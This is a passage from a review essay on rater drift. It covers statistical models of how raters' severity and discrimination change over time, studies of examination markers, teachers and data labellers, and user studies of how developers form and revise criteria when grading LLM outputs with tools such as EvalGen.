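Here βᵣₜ is the severity of rater r in period t. The other terms have the same meaning as in the basic formula, where j is the examinee and dₖ is the difficulty of the step up to score k. Because of the constant, one unit of severity here equals 1.7 logits.

This model estimates Wednesday's severity without using Tuesday's, which wastes information if raters change gradually. Uto's version links the periods:

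βᵣₜ ~ N(βᵣ₍ₜ₋₁₎, σᵣ)

In this model, a rater's severity in each period follows a normal distribution centred on their severity in the previous period, with a standard deviation of σᵣ. The more a rater drifts, the larger σᵣ is. In simulations where two raters scored each examinee, linking periods in this way reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28.

Uto also tried the model on real scores. Ten raters scored the same 134 essays by Japanese university students over four days, a quarter of them each day, and each rater got the essays in a different random order. Five more raters followed instructions to score in a biased way, which made it possible to check whether the model detects a known drift. These are the severity estimates for six of the 15 raters:

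| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | σᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Score normally | −0.94 | −0.97 | −1.00 | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Score normally | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 6 | Score normally | 0.44 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 8 | Score normally | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 11 | Get stricter each day | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
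| 14 | Use mainly scores 2, 3 and 4 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.09 |

The model recovered Rater 11's growing strictness. Among the ten normal raters, Rater 4 changed most, with severity rising by 0.58, or about one logit, between the second day and the fourth. Most of the others were steady. Uto describes Rater 8 as becoming stricter too, but the rise was only 0.18, and in simulations of roughly this size the estimates were typically wrong by 0.14 to 0.24. The differences between raters were larger than any of these changes. Rater 8 was more severe than Rater 3 by at least 1.1 every day, so a student would have gained more from a lenient rater than from being rated on a different day.

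Rater 14 avoided both ends of the scale. This habit appears in the step difficulties, which Uto's model estimates separately for each rater, while the severity estimates look unremarkable. But the model keeps each rater's step difficulties the same for all four days, so it cannot represent a rater who starts avoiding the top score on the third day.

Better papers can also make raters appear more lenient in severity estimates. Park simulated ten raters scoring essays from 1 to 4 on two occasions. The raters kept the same thresholds, but the share of essays that belonged in the top two categories rose from 43% to 57%. A standard model fitted to each occasion placed all three thresholds about 0.9 lower the second time, as if the raters had become more lenient. Such a model needs a link between the two occasions, such as rescored papers, because otherwise it treats the average examinee as equally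 good on both.

### Drift in examinations and classrooms

A rater's severity can change during a single round of scoring. Congdon and McQueen (2000), whose study Park summarises, examined the scores that 16 raters gave to 8,285 elementary school pupils over seven days. They fitted a separate Rasch model to each day and found that severity differed significantly between raters, and between days for the same rater. They concluded that severity should be re-estimated on each occasion. Separate daily models can show how raters' severity changes relative to one another, but on their own they can't show whether the whole group has become harsher or more lenient.

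Hoskens and Wilson found that the harshest and mildest raters drifted towards the mean over five periods of scoring essays from California's Golden State Examination. The raters may really have converged, as people who work together learn what their colleagues expect. The drift may also be partly a statistical effect, because every severity estimate contains some error, and a rater who looks extreme in one period partly because of that error will tend to look less extreme in the next.

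During the scoring, Hoskens and Wilson sent information about severity to the table leaders, who interpreted it for the raters they supervised. A planned comparison with a control condition failed, and the researchers believed this was because of contamination among the table leaders. The effect of the feedback is therefore unknown, although Park cites the study as evidence that it didn't work. In a related study by Wilson and Case (2000), also summarised by Park, raters received feedback based on their severity in each half-day. Significant drift remained, and the feedback helped some raters more than others.

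In the largest study of drift among classroom observers, the differences between raters grew over time. Casabianca, Lockwood and McCaffrey (2015), in *Trends in Classroom Observation Scores*, analysed ratings of 458 middle-school teachers over two years, using a model that separates trends in teaching from trends in the raters. Teaching quality changed little, but the raters' severity changed a great deal in their first days of observation and kept changing for nearly two years. The fast early change resembles the drop in agreement with the prepared codings that Taplin and Reid saw in their student observers as soon as training ended. A study that compares teachers observed in the first week with teachers observed later could therefore mistake a change in the raters' severity for a difference in teaching.

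*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English writing examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, so one year's figures poorly predicted the next year's. The group became more stable when the same people returned and less stable when newcomers replaced many of them. Experienced raters may pass on an understanding of the standard that is not in the rubric, but the records can't confirm this.

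### Why final scores may hardly change

A rater's severity can drift noticeably while students' results stay almost the same. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge (2019), in *Scoring Stability in a Large‐Scale Assessment Program*, studied three consecutive administrations of a test used in several American states. They estimated severity from papers that experts had already scored, so changes in the students could not be mistaken for changes in the raters. Mathematics scoring was relatively stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short answers in English. On essays, they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

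Palermo and colleagues then calculated how much this changed students' scores. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019), a summary from Measurement Incorporated, the testing company where the three work, puts the cumulative effect at less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. That is negligible for a typical student but could matter more to someone tracking a state's average, which usually changes by far less than the full range of scores.

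Much of the explanation is that combining scores dilutes the effect of one rater's drift. In a test marked out of 100, for example, an essay scored from 1 to 5 might count for 20 marks, so that each point is worth four. Ten raters share the work equally, with two scoring each essay. If one rater becomes half a point stricter, the average of the two scores falls by a quarter of a point, and the student loses one mark out of 100. Only a fifth of the students have that rater, so the average for all students falls by 0.2 marks. If another rater becomes more lenient by the same amount, the average for all students does not change.

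The effects on individual students can be larger than the averages. In this example, some students lose a mark and others gain one, which matters to anyone close to the pass mark. With only one rater per essay, these students would lose or gain two marks. If all ten raters become half a point stricter, every student loses two marks, even with a second rater.

Drift shared by a whole group of raters also interferes with comparisons between years. Testing organisations often put two years' tests on one scale by including some of the same questions in both. If raters have become stricter on a shared essay question, the question appears harder, and adjusting for its difficulty can affect every student's score. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* studied this problem in a statewide assessment, using about 1,200 students from one year and 2,000 from the next. Rater severity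 had affected both the writing and reading scores, and the researchers corrected for it using a rescoring of the first year's test. The writing test had only one essay question, alongside 32 to 40 multiple-choice questions, depending on the grade.

Statistical correction can remove some of these effects if it uses recent estimates of each rater's severity. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested how long such estimates remain useful in the clinical skills part of the American medical licensing examination. According to Park, adjusting for severity made scores more precise when the estimates were from the same period or one or two months old. After five or six months, adjusting no longer helped and could make scores worse, because it corrected for a severity that the rater no longer had.

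Park's own results also suggest that changes in severity need not make classification much less accurate. On a teacher certification test, 32 raters showed small individual changes over seven administrations but no significant overall trend. The estimated share of essays placed in the correct category stayed about the same, and making raters stricter or more lenient in simulations had little effect on it. But a statistical model assigned these categories, using estimates of each rater's thresholds to adjust for differences in severity. A strict rater's 3 is as informative as a lenient rater's 4 if the model accounts for who gave each score. A board that reports raw scores does not make this adjustment.

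### Changes in discrimination

Raters can also get better or worse at telling good work from bad without becoming any stricter. Researchers call this ability discrimination, and a common formula for it is:

P = exp[φ(θ − δ)] / (1 + exp[φ(θ − δ)])

P is the probability that a rater gives the higher of two neighbouring scores rather than the lower one, θ is the quality of the work, δ is the threshold between the scores, and φ is discrimination. For an essay one unit above the threshold, P is 73% if φ is 1 and 88% if φ is 2. For an essay exactly at the threshold, P is 50% for either value of φ. As discrimination falls, good essays lose marks and poor ones gain them, so the average score may not change.

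Rater discrimination mattered more than severity in Park's simulations. When discrimination rose by an average of two units, classification accuracy improved by about 20%. A model can adjust for a rater who is always too strict, but it can't recover distinctions the rater didn't make.

The evidence that discrimination changes in practice is less clear. Park analysed a high school writing test that 18 raters scored from 1 to 4 over 12 months. Using a model based on signal detection theory, the approach that separates d′ from c in the dot experiments, Park found a significant rise in discrimination, but two standard rating models showed no change. Most of the essays belonged in the two middle categories, and Park's simulations suggest that this leads one of the standard models to underestimate discrimination. The raters may therefore have improved, but Park had no target scores to check this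 against.

*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a model in which each rater's discrimination can change smoothly over a series of ratings, as it might through learning or fatigue. A separate term lets each rating depend on the quality of the previous item, so that the model does not count a contrast effect as general inconsistency. The paper applies the model to ratings of smells whose order of presentation was recorded. An examination board could do the same only if it had recorded the order in which each rater saw the exam papers.

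Trend scoring is not a good way to find these changes, at least with the usual tests. The tests that Donoghue and Sgammato examined check whether scores have risen or fallen overall. When only discrimination had changed in their simulations, the tests rarely detected the change in small samples.

### Different causes, the same scores

Park repeats a definition of rater drift in which raters "unintentionally redefine their scoring criteria or standards over time". But raters can become more severe without redefining anything. Three raters might each score half a point lower on Friday than on Monday, one because he has raised every threshold, another because he is tired and overlooks good points, and the third because she has started to check quotations. If the form has only an overall score, the records won't show these different reasons.

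A lower average when they rescore Monday's essays would show that all three have changed, but not how. Discrimination could help show how, because raising every threshold equally would not change it, while tiredness would probably reduce it. But checking quotations would also appear to reduce it, since some otherwise excellent essays would now get poor marks. In a statistical model, a rater who has noticed something important could then appear to have become less reliable.

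The timing of a change can help rule out some causes. If tiredness is responsible, scores should recover after a weekend, whereas a new criterion is more likely to last. But recovery on Monday would not prove that the rater had been tired. In the laboratory, people's thresholds also moved with the recent mix of items, so a better batch of papers on Monday may shift the rater's threshold.

Records with separate scores for each trait are more informative. Palermo and colleagues found opposite movements on different essay traits, which a single change in severity can't explain. The raters may have moved their thresholds separately on each trait, or they may have come to understand some of the traits differently. To find out which, a researcher could ask them why they gave particular scores.

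## Studies of teachers and data labellers who form criteria while marking

Some researchers have asked raters for their reasons or recorded them thinking aloud while scoring. Some also question whether changing criteria is an error. D. Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on university assessment, argues that no list of criteria written in advance can cover everything a competent marker should respond to.

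### Sadler's case for emergent criteria

In open-ended work, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, very different responses can be equally good. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, observes that a marker of such work uses only a few of the many criteria that could legitimately apply, and that choosing the relevant ones is part of the skill. A teacher may be unable to list all the criteria beforehand, and a list that suits one student's answer may not suit another's.

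Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that a rubric is a sample from a larger pool of criteria and so leaves out important qualities of some essays. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he had earlier collected more than 50 from such lists, and his collection was still incomplete. He proposes that a list is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that fails to excel on some listed criterion, or a work that is strong on all of them but not good overall. He reports that experienced markers often meet works whose overall quality does not match their scores on the listed criteria.

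Adding more criteria would not solve this, in his view, because criteria affect one another. For example, a joke may help a confident argument but hurt a weak one. Six criteria can combine in 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and a rubric that scores each criterion separately ignores these combinations. Some qualities are also hard or impossible to put into words. The meaning of others, such as coherence, depends partly on the work being marked, so two criteria that seemed distinct beforehand may overlap once marking begins.

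Adding up the scores can also give a high mark to an essay that the marker believes must fail. Suppose a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, each scored from 0 to 5, and a polished essay does not answer the question. It gets 0 for relevance and 5 for everything else, which makes 20 out of 25, or 80%. To make irrelevant essays fail by changing the weights, the marker would have to give relevance more weight than the other four criteria combined.

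Sadler calls a criterion "emergent" if it is missing from the list but turns out to be crucial to judging a particular work. The marker must check that it is not a listed criterion under another name. Sadler exempts some tasks from the argument. When students design a method for solving a technical problem, for example, quality may consist entirely of effectiveness, efficiency and robustness, and then a teacher can and should fix the criteria first.

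Sadler's claim that lists of criteria are incomplete implies only that teachers can discover gaps in them, not that marking changes teachers' standards. A teacher may always have cared about accurate quotations but had no reason to mention them until a student invented some. In that case she has only discovered a gap in her rubric. If reading the essays made her care about something new, she would also judge some of the earlier essays differently, and blind rescoring could show whether she does.

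His evidence on how markers behave comes from conversations with academics. He does not count how many had experienced each problem, and some recognised a problem only after he described it, so they may have been agreeing with a plausible suggestion. When a marker's overall judgment conflicts with the rubric total, he prefers the overall judgment, provided that the marker has judged properly, because it can take more into account. But he accepts that only another person's judgment can confirm it. A marker who feels that an essay deserves more than its total may have noticed a missing criterion, or may be overrating the essay because the previous few were poor.

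### The fairness objection

A teacher who gives students a list of criteria implicitly promises to use only those. A student who loses marks for something else can reasonably complain that she would have worked on it if she had known. The teacher may also have thought of the new criterion while reading her essay and never applied it to the essays marked earlier.

Sadler agrees that using an emergent criterion breaks this promise. But if the marker keeps the promise, the student may never learn what struck the marker most about her work. He reports that markers commonly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think is right, and are reluctant to tell students or colleagues that they do this. The student then gets misleading feedback as well as a mark based on a hidden criterion.

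He replies that fairness requires students to understand in advance how teachers will judge their work, and that a list is only one way to achieve this. He would have students assess their classmates' work and an anonymous answer by the teacher, each as a whole, and then explain their judgments. This practice should teach them to recognise qualities that rarely appear on lists and to notice problems in their own drafts. Sue Bloxham, a professor of academic practice at Cumbria University, likewise proposed telling students that grading depends on "criteria that are often only tacitly understood" and involving them more in assessment.

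Students with this training would probably be less surprised by their marks. But the training does not ensure that a teacher who forms a criterion late in marking applies it to the earlier essays, and it gives students little to cite in an appeal. Sadler also acknowledges that overall judgments suffer from order effects, bias and gradual changes in severity. He does not think the faults of preset criteria justify a return to traditional holistic marking, in which the marker gives one overall grade without scoring criteria separately.

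### Raters thinking aloud

Raters in large examinations have less freedom than university teachers, but unlisted criteria influence their scores too. Lumley (2002), in *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test*, studied an English test that the Australian government used in immigration decisions. He chose four experienced and reliable raters from a pool of 65 and recorded them thinking aloud as each scored 24 texts. They scored each text from 0 to 5 in four categories: task fulfilment, conventions of presentation (such as spelling and layout), cohesion and organisation, and grammar.

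Of the 3,747 comments the raters made about these categories, 89% concerned features that the rating scale explicitly mentions. This suggests that the raters followed the written criteria closely, but the recordings also show raters searching the scale for a way to justify an impression they had already formed.

One rater had trouble with a text that was very short but otherwise quite good. The scale did not mention length or the number of ideas. She thought the text was not full enough to deserve a 4 for task fulfilment, although the description of a 4 seemed to fit it. She then considered taking a mark off for cohesion but could not find a reason to. She gave it 4 for both task fulfilment and cohesion and 3 for grammar, and lowered its presentation score from 4 to 3, citing a couple of spelling errors. An analyst who saw only the scores would conclude that she had found the spelling weak,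 when her main objection was to the length.

In another task, candidates had to describe the house they would like to win in a competition. Some instead explained why they deserved to win one. The raters' training had covered answers of doubtful relevance, and their notes encouraged tolerance, yet they treated two such texts very differently. One rater gave both texts a 1 for task fulfilment, the lowest score available for a text in English, though she thought this rather harsh. Another gave the first text a 2. She was unsure about the second text until she remembered that score and that the first candidate had hardly written anything, and then gave it a 3. A third rater had no objection to the relevance of either text, and a fourth objected only to the second.

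The second rater's reasoning shows how one item can affect the score of the next without any change in criteria. She used her earlier score as a reference point because she could not tell from the scale what to do. Erdosy (2001) quotes an earlier researcher's similar conclusion that raters do not "internalize a predetermined grid that they apply uniformly to every essay".

These recordings weaken the case for using separate criterion scores to diagnose drift. If raters form an overall impression and then score each category to fit it, a change in their spelling scores doesn't necessarily mean they judge spelling differently. Sadler cites a 1963 description of inexperienced markers who decided on a total first and then divided the points among the categories. He also notes that markers often agree on a work's overall grade while disagreeing about its separate qualities.

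In *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, Bloxham summarises a broader argument by critics of university marking policy that a purely technical approach to standards neglects tutors' beliefs, values and habits, and the circumstances of each decision. If they are right, better wording in a rubric will remove only some of the differences between markers.

Lumley deliberately chose texts that had previously received surprising scores, so these difficulties are probably more common in his sample than in ordinary marking. Four raters are also too few to show how widespread each habit is. No rater scored the same text twice in the think-aloud session, so the recordings cannot show whether anyone's criteria changed during it. For example, the rater who wanted more ideas may have wanted them long before the session.

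Spoken reasons may also be rationalisations, since raters who look for respectable reasons to put on a form may do the same when talking to a researcher. The recording of the short text is more convincing than most because the rater admitted she did not know why she would not give it a 4, and she tried several explanations before settling on a score. An experiment could check her explanation by giving some raters the original text and others a longer version with more ideas but the same spelling errors. If the longer version got a higher score for presentation, length would be affecting that score.

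### Revising a rubric midway

A teacher who discovers a missing criterion can add it to the rubric openly, but then she must decide what to do about the essays she has already marked. Suppose she finds invented quotations in the thirteenth of 40 essays. If she checks quotations only from then on, the first 12 students escape a check that the other 28 face. If she also goes back and checks those 12, she treats everyone alike, but the students still had no advance notice of the rule.

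The later a criterion appears, the more essays the teacher has to recheck. A second discovery at the thirtieth essay would mean checking 29 others. She can be sure that she has applied one rubric to the whole class only when no essay still has a mark from an older version. She can reduce the work by reading a varied sample before she gives any marks, much as examination boards have committees score trial papers before the main marking. But the sample may not include the rare essay that reveals a gap in the rubric.

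When a teacher regrades essays for a new criterion, she does not test whether the rest of her standard has stayed the same. She knows the old marks and is looking for one fault, so she may leave the rest of the mark unchanged even if she would now judge it differently. Blind rescoring would test this, but it takes longer because she would have to mark each essay afresh.

### People who relabel the same pages

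Kulesza and colleagues' work on concept evolution is the closest forerunner of the studies of criteria drift among developers who grade LLM outputs. They ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study, on how people's ideas of a category, such as web pages about travel, develop as they label and whether better tools can help.

In a test that Amershi (2016) helped run and described in the talk *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times, so each expert changed about 37 labels. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) found comparable inconsistency across four language tasks, with people contradicting their own earlier answers about 25% of the time.

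To check for more than ordinary inconsistency in the experts' labels, the researchers used a test of symmetry, which compares the number of changes in each direction. With two labels, the usual statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of pages that moved from "yes" to "no", and c is the number that moved from "no" to "yes". If an expert changed 37 labels, 19 one way and 18 the other, χ² would be about 0.03, which is what random slips would tend to produce. If 25 went one way and 12 the other, χ² would be about 4.6, above the usual cutoff of 3.84 for statistical significance. The labels of six of the nine experts changed significantly, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the changes in most cases.

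The test cannot distinguish a moved threshold from a redefined category. It can also miss a change of definition, because if someone started accepting travel blogs and rejecting the same number of airline pages, their changes would look symmetrical. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, note that machine-learning researchers commonly treat all disagreement between labels as noise. They propose a statistical framework that separates ambiguous items, differing interpretations and mistakes.

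The relabelling test also does not establish that labelling caused the change. The experts may have forgotten their earlier decisions or learned something relevant elsewhere in the four weeks between sessions. Unlike the lecture experiments, this test did not randomly assign people to groups that saw different items first. The results therefore show that even specialists' categories are unstable, but they are weaker evidence that the items caused the instability.

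### Structured labelling

In ordinary labelling tools, a person puts each item into one of a few fixed categories. Amershi describes a tool that also lets the labeller make groups within a category. In one example, a labeller has to decide whether pages are about cats. Clear cases go under "definitely cat" or "definitely not cat". The labeller can put a less clear page, such as one about lions or a cat poster, in a separate named group within "cat" or "not cat". The name later reminds them what they decided about similar pages. They can also move a group to the other category, merge it with another or split it. A second version of the tool recommends groups for new items and shows similar items to help the labeller decide.

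Moving a group revises the rule and regrades the affected items at once. If the labeller first accepts cat posters and later decides they should not count, moving the group of posters changes the label of every poster in it. This works only if the labeller had already grouped the posters separately. If they are scattered through the "definitely cat" group, someone has to look through that group again, as the teacher has to do with quotations she never checked.

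The groups also record some of the labeller's reasoning, unlike a list of "yes" and "no" labels. If all the lion pages change category together, the labeller has probably redefined "cat". If only the least catlike page in each group changes, the labeller is more likely to have moved the threshold. The groups are less open to rationalisation than a later explanation, because the labeller makes them to get the labelling done. But their names can be vague, and a labeller may sort by one feature while naming another.

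People who used structured labelling revised their decisions significantly more often than people with the ordinary tool, but they also labelled more consistently, and they preferred it. The revisions probably helped, because people could bring earlier labels into line with later decisions. Someone who never goes back can leave labels based on two incompatible definitions in the same set. An examination board, however, might take frequent revision as a sign of an unreliable rater.

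People can label more consistently and still settle on a definition that doesn't suit the program's purpose. The version that recommends groups might make people more consistent partly by steering them towards its suggestions. A labeller is also freer to choose what "cat" should mean for a new program than a teacher is to change what counts in an essay after students have handed it in.

Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017), in *Revolt*, extended the idea to groups of online workers. Detailed guidelines are hard to write even for simple categories, and when they are incomplete, careful workers may give different labels because they interpret the category differently. Revolt uses these disagreements to find ambiguous cases and sort them into related groups, so that the final labels can wait until the groups are visible. In experiments, this produced high-quality labels without guidelines written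 beforehand. It cost more than ordinary labelling, but later projects that draw the boundary elsewhere can reuse the groups, which offsets some of the cost.

Labels can therefore be consistent even when the definition is settled late, as long as whoever settles it applies it to every group. But a method that looks for disagreement can miss an assumption that all the workers share. If the project needs photographs of real cats and all the workers count cartoon cats too, the method will not detect the problem.

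## User studies of developers who grade LLM outputs

Developers who build products on LLMs usually have more outputs than anyone can read, so many write automatic checks and run them on every output. Some checks are ordinary code and others are prompts for an LLM judge. Each check needs a criterion, so the developer has to say what makes an output good. The nine developers in *Who Validates the Validators?* used EvalGen, a tool that Shreya Shankar and four colleagues built to help developers write criteria and checks.

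### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

The developer starts with a prompt and a batch of LLM outputs from it. GPT-4 suggests pass/fail criteria based on the prompt, such as a word limit or a neutral tone. The developer can edit, delete or add criteria, and chooses whether code or an LLM judge should check each one. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for each criterion while the developer gives outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The developer can instead grade at least five outputs before choosing criteria.

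These grades determine which candidate check EvalGen keeps for each criterion. It uses two measures. Coverage is the share of the outputs graded bad that the checks also fail, and the false failure rate (FFR) is the share of the outputs graded good that the checks fail by mistake. EvalGen combines them into one figure:

Alignment = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) / (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

This is a harmonic mean, so it is low if either part is low. A check that fails every output has perfect coverage but an FFR of 1, so its alignment is 0. A check that passes every output also has an alignment of 0, because its coverage is 0.

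The researchers first compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that writes both criteria and checks without asking the user about them. In one task, an LLM extracted information from 84 medical records without revealing personal details. In the other, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs. SPADE received every grade, while EvalGen received only 16 per task, along with three or four criteria the researchers had chosen.

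| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Products: EvalGen | Products: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Checks selected | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught about 36 of the 49 bad outputs but rejected about 20 of the 51 good ones. On the medical records, both tools missed two-thirds of the bad outputs. EvalGen did better on the product descriptions and equally well on the medical records, with fewer checks on both. The comparison somewhat favours EvalGen, because the same team chose its criteria and supplied the grades that both tools had to match. The criteria stayed fixed throughout, so this test provides no evidence about drift.

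### Nine developers and 100 tweets

For the user study, the researchers advertised on Twitter for people interested in "who validates the validators" and took the first nine who had built LLM products. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes on a video call while thinking aloud. The prompt asked an LLM to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence, and not extract hashtags. Three participants changed the prompt, one of whom switched to a different task.

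Participants began by skimming the 100 outputs. Six then asked for suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded between five and ten outputs first. All of them eventually received GPT-4's suggestions, and they usually removed some and added one or two of their own. They then graded more outputs, some stopping after ten and others continuing for up to ten minutes. After studying a report on how well the checks matched their grades, they ran the checks on all 100 outputs. Three went back for another round, and more than half said they wanted to keep refining their checks.

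Eight of the nine participants were pleased with the suggested criteria, but they were less sure that the resulting checks matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, their answers ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. The researchers attribute this low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. Both participants who had graded first found doing so useful, and one of them discovered rules that the prompt did not contain. A participant who had started with criteria thought that EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 outputs first.

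### New criteria and reinterpreted ones

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. EvalGen did not let them add criteria partway through a round, so they had to finish it and start another. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria.

Two developers first required all of the extracted entities to be proper nouns. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they loosened the rule to require only that most of them be. An output with two proper nouns and one common noun would fail the old rule and pass the new one.

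Participants also interpreted the rule against hashtags differently. Some outputs copied a hashtag such as "#justdoit", while others left out the symbol but still listed "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike". One participant then had to work out whether the rule banned the symbol or the entity, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it". Of two other participants, one did not want Nike extracted at all, and the other wanted it without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code check, which looked for the symbol. The check matched the grades of the participant who wanted "Nike" but not those of the other, and further grading could not help because all the candidate checks had the same fault.

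The hashtag case resembles the gaps that Sadler finds in rubrics. The participants may have had no view about "Nike" until they saw it in an output, in which case they were filling a gap in their rule. The two who went from "all" to "most", however, had already applied a standard and then relaxed it.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. The grades alone would therefore not show that their opinion had changed, and EvalGen would have selected checks to match a standard the participant no longer held. Several other participants instead went back and changed their earlier grades.

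### The argument that criteria never settle

*Who Validates the Validators?* concludes that nobody can fully determine the criteria for an LLM's outputs before judging some of them. It argues that another hour or two would not have settled participants' criteria, because they were adapting them to what the LLM did and new outputs would prompt new changes. Developers also keep changing their prompts and models, which can produce outputs with unfamiliar faults. The published version adds that developers therefore cannot build an evaluation separately from writing prompts and looking at the results.

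They compare grading to the work of courts, where new cases keep testing a legal standard. They cite a US Supreme Court justice's opinion in a 1964 obscenity case, known for the phrase "I know it when I see it", and the legal scholar Paul Gewirtz, who defends judges who do the best they can for now and keep thinking. They also question whether there is any true set of grades for developers to uncover.

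The argument is strongest for new criteria, since a single unforeseen fault is enough to show that a list was incomplete. But if the prompt and model stay the same, additions should become less frequent, because common faults turn up early. Suppose a fault occurs in 5% of outputs. A developer who reads 20 randomly chosen outputs has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once, and one who reads 100 has a 99% chance. For a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, the chances are 18% and 63%, so rare faults may keep the list from ever being complete.

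Thresholds may behave differently. If developers judge each output partly against others they have seen, as people did in the experiments with dots, a better model could raise their expectations no matter how long their list of criteria is. Forty minutes with one batch of outputs is not enough to test this.

### What caused the changes

The sessions show that developers revise their criteria while grading, but not why. Most participants started from GPT-4's list, so someone who added a criterion may have been correcting the list rather than changing their mind. Participants may also have revised their criteria because the report on the checks showed where a check disagreed with their grades, or because they had more time to think about the task. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate these influences from the effect of seeing the outputs.

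EvalGen's way of choosing outputs may also have influenced participants' grading. It alternates between outputs that the candidate checks suggest are bad and ones they suggest are good. This is more dependable than random selection, whose alignment varied widely over ten trials in the researchers' own test. But the mix of good and bad outputs a participant grades can then differ from the mix in the full batch, and a different mix can move a rater's threshold.

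An experiment like those with the lectures could separate them. Two groups of developers would first get different batches, and then everyone would write criteria for the same third batch and grade it. Blind rescoring of some early outputs would show whether each developer's standard had moved.

Neither test would establish that the later criteria were better. Requiring only that most entities be proper nouns makes the LLM pass more often. That may be sensible if an editor will check the results, but not if a program will add them straight to a database. To judge the revision, the researchers would have needed an outside measure, such as the errors that users found in the finished product.

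### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

EvalGen's participants looked at outputs first, so we don't know what criteria they would have written without seeing any. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, had people write criteria before they saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had been helped by a dietitian or tutor. Each participant read a request to an LLM, such as one for weight-loss advice, and spent about ten minutes writing criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different LLMs and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding to their criteria. Each participant did this for three requests, and five LLMs also went through the same two stages of writing and revising criteria.

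Both experts and lay people wrote new criteria in response to errors and omissions in the answers. Experts also began to focus on presentation. The table gives the average number of criteria per dietitian for some of the themes the researchers identified.

| Theme | Written before seeing answers | Added or revised afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dietary information | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
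| Personalisation | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Safety of diets | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that some themes declined because the answers may have narrowed participants' focus. But the right-hand column counts only criteria that people added or revised at the second stage. A dietitian who had already asked for follow-up questions didn't need to write that again, so the fall from 2.6 to 0.6 does not mean that dietitians stopped caring about follow-up questions.

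Some of the new criteria clearly came from particular answers. After an LLM recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should include neither. She also had a criterion against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so she may only have been extending a standard she already held. Others were based on what an answer had done well. Experts, lay people and LLMs all wrote criteria that rewarded clear organisation when answers used headings and lists, and the three groups' criteria became more alike.

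Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where a machine-learning model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones. A grader who requires a bulleted list may have a lasting preference for lists, or may just have seen three answers that happened to have them. The researchers consider overfitting more worrying in experts than in lay people, because experts are supposed to contribute professional standards that don't depend on the answer in front of them. The LLMs had the same tendency and mostly described features already present in the answers, whereas people also asked for what was missing.

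They therefore recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any outputs, and bringing them back later, if there is money for it, to look for errors and omissions. EvalGen's designers instead want people to refine their criteria while they grade outputs. They disagree about whether seeing outputs mostly helps people learn what matters or mostly distracts them from it. Szymanski and colleagues' study can't settle this either, because everyone saw the same three answers to each request, and no group got another 15 minutes to think without seeing any answers. The researchers also did not test whether either set of criteria produced more reliable scores.

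Some development teams already set criteria before grading and revisit them afterward. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes one that was building an educational chatbot. Experts first edited draft criteria in a shared document. Later they compared the chatbot's answers with an LLM judge's ratings, found where the ratings differed from their own assessments, and said whether the criteria captured what mattered. This sequence lets a team record what the experts wanted at the start and see what they changed later.

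### Changing criteria to suit the judge

People also revise their criteria in response to an LLM judge that applies them. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 15 IBM employees who had experience evaluating models. Participants wrote criteria for three kinds of text: summaries of an article, office party invitations that should be inclusive, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. They did each task twice, once with the judge scoring each text separately and once with it comparing texts in pairs. They could revise their criteria and rerun the judge until they were satisfied, and they ran it 131 times in all.

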